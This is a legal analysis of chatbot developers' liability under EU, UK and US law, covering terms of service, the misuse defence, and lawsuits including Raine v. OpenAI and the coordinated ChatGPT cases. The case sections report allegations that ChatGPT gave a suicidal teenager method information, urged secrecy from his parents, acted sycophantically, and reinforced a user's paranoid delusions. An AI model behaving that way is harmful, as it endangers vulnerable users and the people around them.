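A general-purpose chatbot is not normally high-risk, so its developer does not have to carry out the Article 9 assessment. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act takes from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A developer that forbids customers to use its chatbot for hiring can therefore stay outside the high-risk rules. A business that turns the chatbot into a hiring tool anyway can take on the provider's duties, including testing it for that use.

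Other parts of the AI Act do cover chatbots. The Act has banned certain manipulative and exploitative systems since February 2025, and since August 2026 it has required that people be able to tell when they are talking to a machine. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have also had to test them adversarially and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to things like public health and security. These testing and risk-reduction obligations give developers a legal reason to train against help with biological weapons, even though a court would mostly blame the person who built the weapon. They are much less relevant to injuries to a single user, such as burns.

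A breach of the AI Act can also trigger the presumption about mandatory safety rules in a product liability case. A hiring-software company that skipped its misuse assessment might face that presumption if the omission led to an injury. It is less clear whether the duties on general-purpose models count as product safety requirements for this purpose. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims outside the Product Liability Directive, then withdrew it. Members of the European Parliament are divided over bringing such rules back, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

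### Design first, warnings last

Neither EU law explains in detail what a manufacturer should do about a misuse it has foreseen. Safety engineers have a standard answer, set out in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for the committees that write safety standards. The designer first tries to remove the hazard, then adds protective measures such as guards if some danger remains, and uses warnings and instructions only for what is left after that. Removing the hazard comes first because guards fail or people take them off, and many users never read the instructions. Article 9 of the AI Act follows the same order for high-risk systems.

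The guide defines misuse in terms of "readily predictable human behaviour", a phrase repeated in recital 46 of the Product Liability Directive. According to a note in the guide, people working on consumer safety increasingly use "reasonably foreseeable use" to cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse. This suggests EU legislators may have changed little when they removed "misuse" from Article 7.

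For a chatbot, removing the hazard could mean leaving dangerous procedures out of the training data so that the model never learns them. Filters, age checks and account suspensions are protective measures. The usage policy and the warning under the chat box that the model can make mistakes count as instructions to users.

Refusal training is harder to classify. It resembles safer design because it changes the model itself, but the model usually still has the dangerous knowledge, and users can reach it with a jailbreak, much as a carpenter might take the guard off a saw. On that view, refusals are a protective measure, and the developer should first have asked whether the model needed the knowledge at all. Often it did, since the chemistry that helps an arsonist also helps a firefighter. Training the model to leave working details out of fiction would still reduce the hazard, whereas a usage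 policy clause against starting fires would only warn about it.

### The United Kingdom

Britain still uses the older European approach. Under section 3 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product has a defect if its safety is "not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". The court considers how the manufacturer marketed the product, what instructions and warnings it gave, when it supplied the product, and what people might reasonably be expected to do with it. The last factor covers predictable misuse, although the test does not use the word "misuse". A careless victim recovers less, and the manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability.

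Warnings can carry more weight under British law than under the new EU directive. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a fractured hip implant, the High Court took account of the manufacturer's warnings to surgeons and found no defect. Surgeons are trained to understand such warnings, however, so the decision is of limited use to a company that shows teenagers a one-line disclaimer.

The bigger obstacle for a British claimant is that the Act defines a product as goods or electricity. Software inside a car is part of the car, but a chatbot on a website may not count as goods or as part of any goods. In that case, the user has to sue in negligence and prove that the developer was careless. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, began a review of the Act in 2025, partly because of software and AI. It planned to publish a consultation paper in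 the second half of 2026, and any reform would then need legislation. Northern Ireland has to implement the new EU directive, as the law firm CMS notes in *Transposition Time*, so a chatbot user in Belfast could have a strict liability claim that a user in Liverpool may not have.

### A case that could come out differently

Suppose the man with the thriller uses the chatbot's instructions to burn down his neighbour's house on purpose. A California jury could still hold the developer responsible if a better-trained model was feasible, because the developer's refusal training suggests it expected criminals to ask for such instructions.

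A European judge might not need to ask what the developer expected. Arson is neither lawful nor a reasonable kind of misuse, so a judge who follows the recitals closely would find that it falls outside the foreseeable use a product has to be safe for, and that the model is not defective. The American rules depend on what the developer could predict, while under the recitals it also matters whether the user behaved acceptably.

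The neighbour would reply that Article 7 covers all the circumstances, and that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot to withstand a well-known trick. She could also cite recital 55, which contemplates full liability when a criminal exploits a security flaw in a defective product. If the judge agreed with her, the developer would be liable for her whole loss, no matter how much of the fault a Georgia jury would have assigned to the arsonist.

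## What terms of service can and cannot shift to the user

The man in the garage had to accept the developer's terms of service before he could ask his question, but his neighbour never agreed to them. The man promised not to use the model for anything harmful, acknowledged that its answers might be wrong, and agreed that the developer would owe him little more than $100. Courts enforce different clauses against different people, so the developer still needs the misuse defence. The cap on damages is one of the weakest clauses in an injury case.

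The table compares the American consumer terms of three developers: OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026; Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025; and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October 2026. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the chatbot Grok. The table also draws on the developers' usage policies: OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) of 20 November, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of 14 August, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. Anthropic's policy is undated, but *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, dates it to 12 November 2026.

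| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Include self-harm promotion, weapons, fraud and illicit activities | Similar but more detailed; also sexually explicit content | Shorter list, including harm to human life, fraud and "nudifying" real people |
| Minimum age | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 | 18 | 13; under 18, a parent must give permission and accept the terms |
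| Bypassing safeguards | Banned, as is unsolicited safety testing | Banned without authorisation, including jailbreaks | Banned without written consent, including jailbreaks |
| Relying on answers | Not as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice | Not without independent confirmation | Not as the truth or as professional advice |
| Cap on damages | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or the amount paid, whichever is greater, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
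| Indemnity from the user | Businesses and organisations only | All users | All users |

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (last modified 17 December 2024) has a similar list of banned uses, including self-harm, violent extremism and illegal activities. According to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*, Meta limits its liability to $100 or 12 months' payments, whichever is greater, and 226 of the 325 platforms ConductAtlas follows have clauses of this kind. Caps like these are routine in web contracts, so they are poor evidence of how much harm developers expect their chatbots to do.

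### The cap on damages

American courts generally do not let a company use a consumer contract to escape product liability for personal injury. Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third), disclaimers, waivers and limits on remedies do not bar or reduce an otherwise valid claim for harm to a person from a new product. The Restatement reasons that ordinary consumers lack the information and bargaining power to give up such rights fairly.

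California's rule is older. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), a driver and his sister were seriously injured in a crash that he blamed on his new car's brakes. The dealer argued that its sales contract excluded liability for injuries. The state's supreme court held that the exclusion did not affect a strict liability claim.

SpaceXSI disclaims responsibility for "personal injury or property damage, of any nature whatsoever". If its chatbot is a product, the personal injury disclaimer probably has no effect in a product liability case. Anthropic excludes damages "even if the damages are foreseeable". Contract law normally lets people recover only losses that were foreseeable when they made the contract, and the phrase is meant to exclude even those. It does not remove foreseeable misuse from a product liability case.

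A cap may still work for property damage, because section 18 covers only harm to persons. If $700,000 of the man's $1 million loss came from his burns and $300,000 from the garage, and the developer bore 40 per cent of the fault, California's comparative fault rule would give him $280,000 for the burns and $120,000 for the garage. If he paid $20 a month under terms like OpenAI's, a court that enforced the cap on the garage alone would cut the $120,000 to $240, a year's subscription.

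The cap would matter much more if the court decided that a chatbot is a service. The man would then have to sue for negligence, and many states let customers waive negligence claims in advance, as people do when they join a gym, though usually not claims for gross negligence. He could therefore recover hundreds of thousands of dollars if the court treats the chatbot as a product, but might be limited to $240 if the court treats it as a service.

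All three companies add that their limits apply only as far as the law allows. This saves them from writing a different cap for each state, but it leaves users to find out which parts are void. Birhane (2026) studied the terms of six generative AI services from the viewpoint of a consumer in the EU, where developers cannot contract out of liability for injuries, and cites earlier research showing that people understand these agreements poorly. A user who believes he can recover at most $100 may never call a lawyer, in which case an unenforceable clause would still have lowered the developer's share of liability.

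Clauses about how users can sue can help a developer more than the cap, because section 18 does not forbid them and federal law requires courts to enforce most arbitration agreements. OpenAI's users agree to arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and they give up class actions. One retired judge or California lawyer then decides questions that would normally go to a jury, such as whether the misuse was foreseeable. SpaceXSI's users agree to sue in either of two Texas counties and to bring state-law claims within two years and a day. These clauses do not bind the neighbour, who has no contract with the developer and can take her whole claim to court.

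### Who indemnifies whom

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Anthropic and SpaceXSI require every user to give one for claims arising from that user's activity. The neighbour could still collect from the developer, but the developer could then demand the money back from the man.

A developer might not recover much from a user's promise to repay it. In the California version of the garage fire, the developer paid the neighbour $760,000 because the user had no money, so his promise would be worth nothing. Even when the user can pay, courts may read the promise narrowly. SpaceXSI's terms specify Texas law, under which a company can be indemnified for its own negligence only if the contract expressly provides for it. SpaceXSI's clause does not, so the company would probably recover nothing for its own 40 per cent share of the fault.

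For copyright claims, developers promise to cover the customer. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, the company covers businesses that use ChatGPT Enterprise or build on its models through its programming interface when someone claims that an output infringes intellectual property. Individual subscribers get no such promise. If ChatGPT reproduced a page of a bestseller for a law firm using ChatGPT Enterprise and for a student with an individual subscription, and both published it without realizing it was copied, OpenAI could have to pay the firm's costs if it were sued, while the student would pay his own.

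The business loses this protection if it or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant citation, filtering or safety features, modified the output, or knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. In September 2023, Microsoft made a similar promise to defend commercial customers of its Copilot assistants as long as they used the built-in guardrails and content filters. It later extended the promise to companies building their own applications on its Azure OpenAI Service, with further conditions, including testing and an instruction to the model not to infringe.

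These arrangements resemble fire insurance that requires a working smoke alarm. The developer specifies the safeguards and pays if they fail, provided the customer has kept them switched on. This gives the customer a reason to leave them on. The developer has a strong reason to make them work, because it bears close to 100 per cent of the liability for the claims it covers.

OpenAI's service terms contain no equivalent promise for physical injuries. A consumer who leaves every safeguard on and gets hurt anyway has to rely on tort law, and under the terms he accepted, he uses outputs at his "sole risk". Bargaining power probably explains much of the difference, since a large company can refuse to buy a product that might expose it to copyright suits.

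### Minors and bereaved families

In most American states, a minor can cancel a contract. A 15-year-old who accepted OpenAI's terms, with or without her parents' permission, could therefore usually escape both the liability cap and the arbitration clause. Breaking the age rule would not by itself defeat her claim, because it is predictable that minors will break it and juries generally judge a child's carelessness by what is reasonable for someone of that age.

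The age rule is more useful to a developer that enforces it. *Grok and @grok on X*, an assessment by the American children's media charity Common Sense Media, found minimal age checks on Grok even though xAI required parental permission for teenagers. Grok also had a voice mode for children, with "Kids Story Time", so xAI can hardly argue that it did not expect children to use it. Anthropic's 18-plus rule gives it a stronger basis for that argument, but only if the company makes a serious effort to keep younger users out.

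SpaceXSI also makes parents responsible for everything their child does with the service. If a mother sued over her son's injury, the company might then demand that she reimburse it for the cost of the lawsuit. States disagree about whether a parent can sign away a child's own right to compensation in advance, but section 18 should protect that right in a product liability case.

When a user dies, his estate can usually bring the claim he would have had if he had lived, subject to any valid contract he made. His relatives can also sue for wrongful death, which compensates them for their own losses, such as the support he would have provided. California treats wrongful death as the relatives' own claim, so an arbitration agreement they never signed often does not bind them. Texas derives their claim from the dead person's rights, and its supreme court held in 2009 that a worker's arbitration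 agreement bound his family. A Grok user's relatives may therefore find it harder to avoid the procedural clauses than a ChatGPT user's relatives would. In both states a jury can reduce the family's damages because of the user's own fault, and his breach of the usage policy may be part of the evidence.

### Warnings about false answers

A warning can protect a developer even against a claim by someone who never agreed to the developer's terms. In 2023 the journalist Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board he sat. ChatGPT falsely answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company on 19 May 2025 without a trial.

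Cason found that a reasonable reader in the position of Riehl, the journalist, could not have taken the answer for fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) attributes this finding to OpenAI's disclaimers and Riehl's admission that he had not believed the answer. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* adds that Riehl knew chatbots invent things and thought the claim was fishy. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, also credits the warnings and the red flags in the conversation. The ABA Journal reported that Cason found neither negligence nor actual malice (knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is).

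Walters had not accepted the disclaimers, but OpenAI's defence did not require him to. Defamation harms a person through what other people believe about him, so it mattered what Riehl had read and believed. By contrast, the neighbour's house burns regardless of what the man believed about the chatbot's accuracy. Even a defamation case could come out differently if the reader trusted the answer and repeated it, and a Georgia trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

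A general warning about mistakes is also poorly suited to some harms. A chatbot that encourages a despairing teenager to keep his plans from his parents can harm him even if he believes nothing false. For false statements about people, though, *Walters* suggests that a developer can reduce its liability with a one-sentence warning under the chat box, which costs far less than training the model to make fewer errors.

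### What a ban proves

Banning a use in its terms helps a developer raise the misuse defence, because the developer can then show that the user broke a promise. OpenAI has cited its terms this way against the Raine family. But a plaintiff can also show the ban to a jury as evidence that the developer foresaw the use, much as the Maynards could use Snap's warning not to "Snap and drive".

A specific ban is better evidence than a broad one that a developer foresaw a misuse. OpenAI's prohibition of "any illegal, harmful, or abusive activity" is so broad that it shows little about whether the company foresaw any particular danger. Its usage policy is more specific and prohibits "underaged sexual or violent roleplay" and promoting dangerous challenges to minors. Anthropic prohibits asking for ways to hide self-harm from others. Neither company could plausibly call those uses too extraordinary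 to foresee.

Some bans have covered things that ordinary customers do every day. In October 2025 OpenAI prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Read literally, the rule might have barred someone from asking ChatGPT about his own rash. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a note to clients from the law firm Baker Donelson, described the changes as essentially an attempt to limit liability.

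The version in force since November 2026 is narrower and covers people who build or offer tools that give such advice to others. OpenAI still says it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating illness, although it sells ChatGPT for Healthcare and tells its users to exercise independent professional judgment. A jury deciding what use was foreseeable would probably give more weight to how people use the product than to OpenAI's stated intent.

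The date of a ban can matter as much as its wording. OpenAI's changelog goes back to February 2021, and Anthropic promises to revise its policy as it learns about "unanticipated risks", so a plaintiff can compare versions to argue that a company knew of a danger before an injury. Changes made after the injury are less useful to her. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) clarified the company's protections for children and teenagers, but federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use later safety measures to prove an earlier defect. The rule exists so that companies can fix a problem without creating evidence against themselves.

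A developer would gain little by leaving a known danger off its list of banned uses, because its refusal training could still show that it foresaw the use. It would also lose an argument for putting more of the fault on the user. On balance, developers have good reason to ban a wide range of uses, even if they do nothing to make the model refuse them.

A ban in Grok's terms did not stop users from making sexualised images of real people. They began producing them in large numbers in late December 2025 and had made at least 20,000 by the time of *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), a January paper on gaps in developers' terms and the law. The paper describes this as a breach of Grok's terms and reports that little had been done to stop it, even though xAI had said it would suspend the users responsible. SpaceXSI's current policy expressly prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons".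 But the people pictured can be harmed without ever having accepted Grok's terms, and once thousands of users are ignoring a rule, the company cannot call the next breach unforeseeable.

Enforcing a ban makes it more credible. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes using automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, and OpenAI and Anthropic also monitor their users. A developer that suspends people for breaking its rules can show a jury that it meant them. But if its systems flagged a dangerous conversation and nobody acted, a plaintiff's lawyers can use the same records to show that the company had been alerted to what that user was doing.

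## What has happened when AI developers blamed the user in court

In November 2025, in *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI told a California court that a 16-year-old boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. The case is the clearest example of an AI developer using the misuse defence against an injury claim. A year later, no judge or jury appears to have decided whether the defence works. Courts have been considering preliminary questions, such as whether a chatbot is a product and whether its answers are protected speech.

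### The Raine case

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide. In the *First Amended Complaint*, their lawyers at Edelson PC claim design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, so part of the case could survive a ruling that ChatGPT is not a product.

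The family alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon confided in it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. ChatGPT allegedly gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign, and kept the conversation going after he showed it evidence of earlier attempts. The family blames several features of GPT-4o, the model he was using. It remembered personal details, imitated human warmth, tended to agree with whatever he told it (sycophancy), prolonged conversations, and was available all night.

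The lawyers also allege that OpenAI loosened its rules. They claim that in 2022 ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI allegedly replaced the refusal with an instruction to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to take extra care in risky situations. By the family's count, Adam's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April.

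If these allegations are right, the Raines can cite OpenAI's own earlier rule as a safer design and don't need to find one in a competitor's product. OpenAI could hardly call that rule unworkable, but it could argue that the rule was worse for users, since someone in crisis who gets a one-line refusal may not seek help elsewhere. The family's lawyers acknowledge that the 2024 instructions also told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm, though they call the combination contradictory. A jury might prefer a third design, in which the model keeps offering support but never gives information about methods.

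The family's original complaint alleged that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and that it used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not to stop conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). That would fit a developer that worked harder on harms it could not blame on users, but it could also reflect a difference in difficulty. A copyright filter can look for known strings of text, whereas recognising danger in months of conversation takes judgement, and a mistake in either direction can hurt someone.

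OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, it argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, deliberately worked around the safety filters and repeatedly disguised his intentions. It added that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI denied ChatGPT caused his death and alleged "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI also argued that its usage policy prohibits using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

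OpenAI took a softer tone in public. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), posted the same day, the company offered its sympathy and wrote that its response included "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and circumstances. It accused the family of quoting his chats selectively, but did not mention misuse. The difference may mean little. Defendants can lose a defence they leave out of their answer, so lawyers tend to list every one they might need. That makes the list a poor guide to what OpenAI would emphasise at trial.

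The family and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, disputed OpenAI's account and accused the company of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety. They had already argued in their complaint that the death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, and in December the family chose to keep only part of them sealed.

"Unforeseeable" is the weakest claim in OpenAI's list, because its own usage policy explicitly bans this use. The 100 referrals are harder to assess because both sides can use them. OpenAI can argue that the safeguard worked until Adam evaded it, while the family can argue that a system that detected a crisis 100 times had ample reason to do more than repeat the same response. The referrals are also hard to reconcile with the claim that Adam hid his intentions, since the model would have had no reason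 to refer him if he had hidden them successfully. But he may have hidden them in some conversations and not in others, so the transcripts matter a great deal.

OpenAI could benefit from the misuse without proving that it was unforeseeable. A jury that found a defect could still reduce the damages if it thought Adam was partly at fault, although it would judge him by what is reasonable for a 16-year-old. The terms of use help OpenAI less, because a minor can usually cancel the contract. OpenAI's best chance of paying nothing is probably to argue that its product did not legally cause Adam's death. Older cases treat suicide as an independent act, with some exceptions, and the family's allegations about dependency are meant to bring Adam within those exceptions.

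### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products. OpenAI has argued in the California cases that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If it wins that argument, the families will have to prove carelessness, and the caps on damages in the terms of service will be more likely to limit what adult users can recover.

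American courts had faced a similar problem with books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating a poisonous species. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. The Ninth Circuit distinguished those charts from books and suggested that software might belong with the charts. A chatbot resembles both, since people use it as a tool but it mostly produces prose.

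The best-known ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with fictional characters on the app Character.AI. She sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also kept Google and the founders in the case, according to Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia.

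Conway's distinction works better for age checks than for a model's training. The Raines complain about ChatGPT's memory and sycophancy, among other features. Memory is clearly part of the app's design. Sycophancy is too, because it comes from training, but users encounter it only in the words of the answers. If judges throw out claims about those words, plaintiffs will concentrate on age checks, parental controls and crisis alerts, and developers will have a stronger legal reason to improve those features than to train a less flattering model.

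Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and her ruling does not bind other judges. She never had to apply the distinction to evidence, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much the companies paid or whether the users' conduct reduced the amount.

### Free speech and Section 230

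Character Technologies had also asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's case under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to punish speech, including through private lawsuits. The company argued that its users have a right to receive its characters' messages. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a language model's output is speech. The company could have raised the question again later, but it settled.

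The Raine case may also raise the question of whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The day after the family sued, legal experts predicted that the outcome could depend on the answer, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025). The argument for OpenAI is that a novel containing the same words would be protected, and that readers have rights as well as authors. The argument against it is that nobody at OpenAI chose the words or meant anything by them.

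Even if a chatbot's answers count as speech, the First Amendment would not necessarily protect all of them. In 2014 Minnesota's supreme court reviewed the conviction of a man who had posed as a nurse online and urged strangers to kill themselves. It held that the state could not punish someone merely for encouraging or advising suicide, but could punish someone for assisting it, including with words that enable a particular person to do it. By that reasoning, a chatbot's bleak philosophical remarks would be much better protected than practical instructions to a user who has disclosed a suicide plan.

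Section 230, the law at issue in the federal Snapchat case, protects internet companies only for information that came from someone else, and it counts anyone even partly responsible for creating the information as a source. This is a problem for AI developers because their models compose answers, rather than displaying posts that users wrote, as a social network does. During a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI-generated content went beyond selecting other people's material and would not be protected. His remark was an aside in a case about video recommendations, so it has no legal force.

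A developer might argue that users supply the harmful content in their prompts and the model only elaborates on it. This is close to the misuse defence, since both blame the user for the harm. It is more plausible when a user pastes in a threatening letter and asks for better grammar than when the model raises a subject the user had not mentioned. The argument is also hard to reconcile with a free-speech defence in which the developer claims the answers as its own expression, though lawyers may plead both.

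Stan (2026) wrote in June, in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, that courts had rejected the Section 230 defence for chatbots. *Garcia* does not establish that, because Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss. AI developers may trust the defence less than social media companies do, but no appeal court has settled whether it applies to chatbots.

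### The coordinated California cases

By early 2026, OpenAI faced similar suits across California. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 of them as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and shared legal questions while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. OpenAI supported it, but the Raines, whose case was the oldest of the 12, opposed it. Murphy's order halted their case. It barred further proceedings on challenges to the pleadings, which are arguments that a claim should fail even if all the alleged facts are true, until a trial judge took over.

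That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers in August to lead the plaintiffs' side and warned them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December, The San Francisco Focal counted 33 suits and still described whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central question. Schulman does not appear to have ruled on the pleadings or set a trial date.

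The plaintiffs' lawyers told the court they expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in every case, but the users' conduct varies widely. Of the eight cases in the original petition, five involve deaths and only two of the users were minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior*. Four of the families allege that ChatGPT's conduct violated California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Under this theory, known as negligence per se, the violation itself would count as evidence of negligence if a court accepted the argument. The families would have to explain how software can act deliberately, or show that people at OpenAI did.

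The misuse defence would have less factual support in a newer case. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, alleges that after his 15-year-old son Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas the boy had not asked about. Mathias died in April 2026. His father's lawyers describe him as a healthy boy with no history of mental illness who became convinced that life was suffering (Tech Justice Law, 2026). They allege that when he asked whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone.

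If that account is accurate, Mathias did not trick the model. OpenAI could still cite its ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm, but a boy who asks a chatbot whether he should live is asking for help as much as breaking a rule. If his question counted as misuse, the people who most need a safeguard would lose their legal claim because they showed that need. OpenAI would do better to dispute causation, since months of philosophical conversation may not explain a death, or to argue that its safeguards were reasonable given what it knew in 2026.

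The slow pace of these cases limits what developers can learn from them. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and had released GPT-5.5 by April 2026, so a verdict on GPT-4o in 2027 or later would concern a design it had already replaced. Until then, developers have to estimate their share of liability from undisclosed settlements, one trial judge's ruling and their lawyers' predictions.

### When the victim was someone else

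Blaming the user works differently when the user has killed or threatened someone else. The victim did nothing wrong and never accepted the terms of service, but the user's violent crime may look more like the sole cause of the harm than a teenager's despair does.

The killing of Suzanne Adams, 83, led both her estate and her killer's estate to sue. In August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed her and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had come to believe that she was spying on him. In December her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). About three weeks later Soelberg's estate sued in federal court over his suicide (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked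 murder-suicide*).

The mother's case joined the coordinated proceedings. OpenAI wanted the son's case dismissed or paused while the state court dealt with hers. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, because the mother's case concerns a killing and the son's a suicide, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Seeborg was deciding which courts should hear the claims, not whether OpenAI was liable.

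If California's rules on shared fault apply, the two estates could recover different amounts for the same conversations. Suppose a jury found ChatGPT defective, put 80 per cent of the fault on Soelberg and valued each death at $1 million. His estate would recover $200,000. If $100,000 of his mother's losses were economic, her estate would recover $280,000, made up of that full amount plus 20 per cent of the remaining $900,000. The gap is modest because few people depend financially on an 83-year-old, so most of the damages would be non-economic, and California divides those by fault. OpenAI would owe far more for the death of a young parent, even with the same division of blame.

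OpenAI has directly disputed foreseeability in a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

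That defense works better against a claim that OpenAI should have warned somebody than against a claim of defective design. American law rarely requires a company to protect strangers from a third person, and a company can't easily warn people about a plan it doesn't know about. A design claim depends on whether OpenAI should have expected people planning violence to use ChatGPT at all, and it plainly did, since it prohibits such use. The plaintiff would still have to show that a safer design would have responded differently to the conversations and that this would have changed what the gunman did.

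OpenAI may find it harder to claim that it did not know of the danger before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. An attacker killed eight people there on 10 February 2026, according to Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that has filed seven suits for victims and their families. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not tell the authorities, Michigan Public (2026) reported. They also argue that ChatGPT was defective because it did not challenge the attacker or suggest real-world help.

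Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 9 April for a San Francisco woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe, alleges that GPT-4o convinced her former boyfriend that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were after him. GPT-4o also allegedly wrote dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her, which he used to harass her. One gave him an integrity score of 96 per cent and her 26 per cent. In August 2025 an automated system allegedly shut down his account for activity involving mass-casualty weapons, but a member of OpenAI's safety staff decided this was a mistake and restored it. Doe reported him to OpenAI in November. The company allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no action. Police arrested him in January 2026.

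Doe has not seen the man's chat logs. Her lawyers rely on the reports he sent out, his descriptions of his conversations, and emails with OpenAI, so the logs could strengthen or complicate her account.

Her leading claim is negligent entrustment, which traditionally covers people who lend a car to a driver they know is drunk. To win, she has to show that the user was dangerous and that OpenAI knew or should have known it. His misconduct is therefore part of her case, and the more OpenAI blames him, the more it invites questions about why it restored his account.

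This makes the Doe and Tumbler Ridge suits less relevant to model training than the Raine case. If plaintiffs win suits like Doe and Tumbler Ridge, developers will have good reason to employ more reviewers, act on complaints and decide when to call the police. They might also be tempted to monitor users less closely, because a company that never flags an account has fewer embarrassing records. That would be risky where courts ask what the developer should have known. A defect claim does not create the same temptation, because the developer can answer it by showing that its model behaved well.

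### Why the states accuse OpenAI of deception

State attorneys general have mostly avoided the argument about defects and misuse. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, accusing them of breaking its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. Oregon sued in November.

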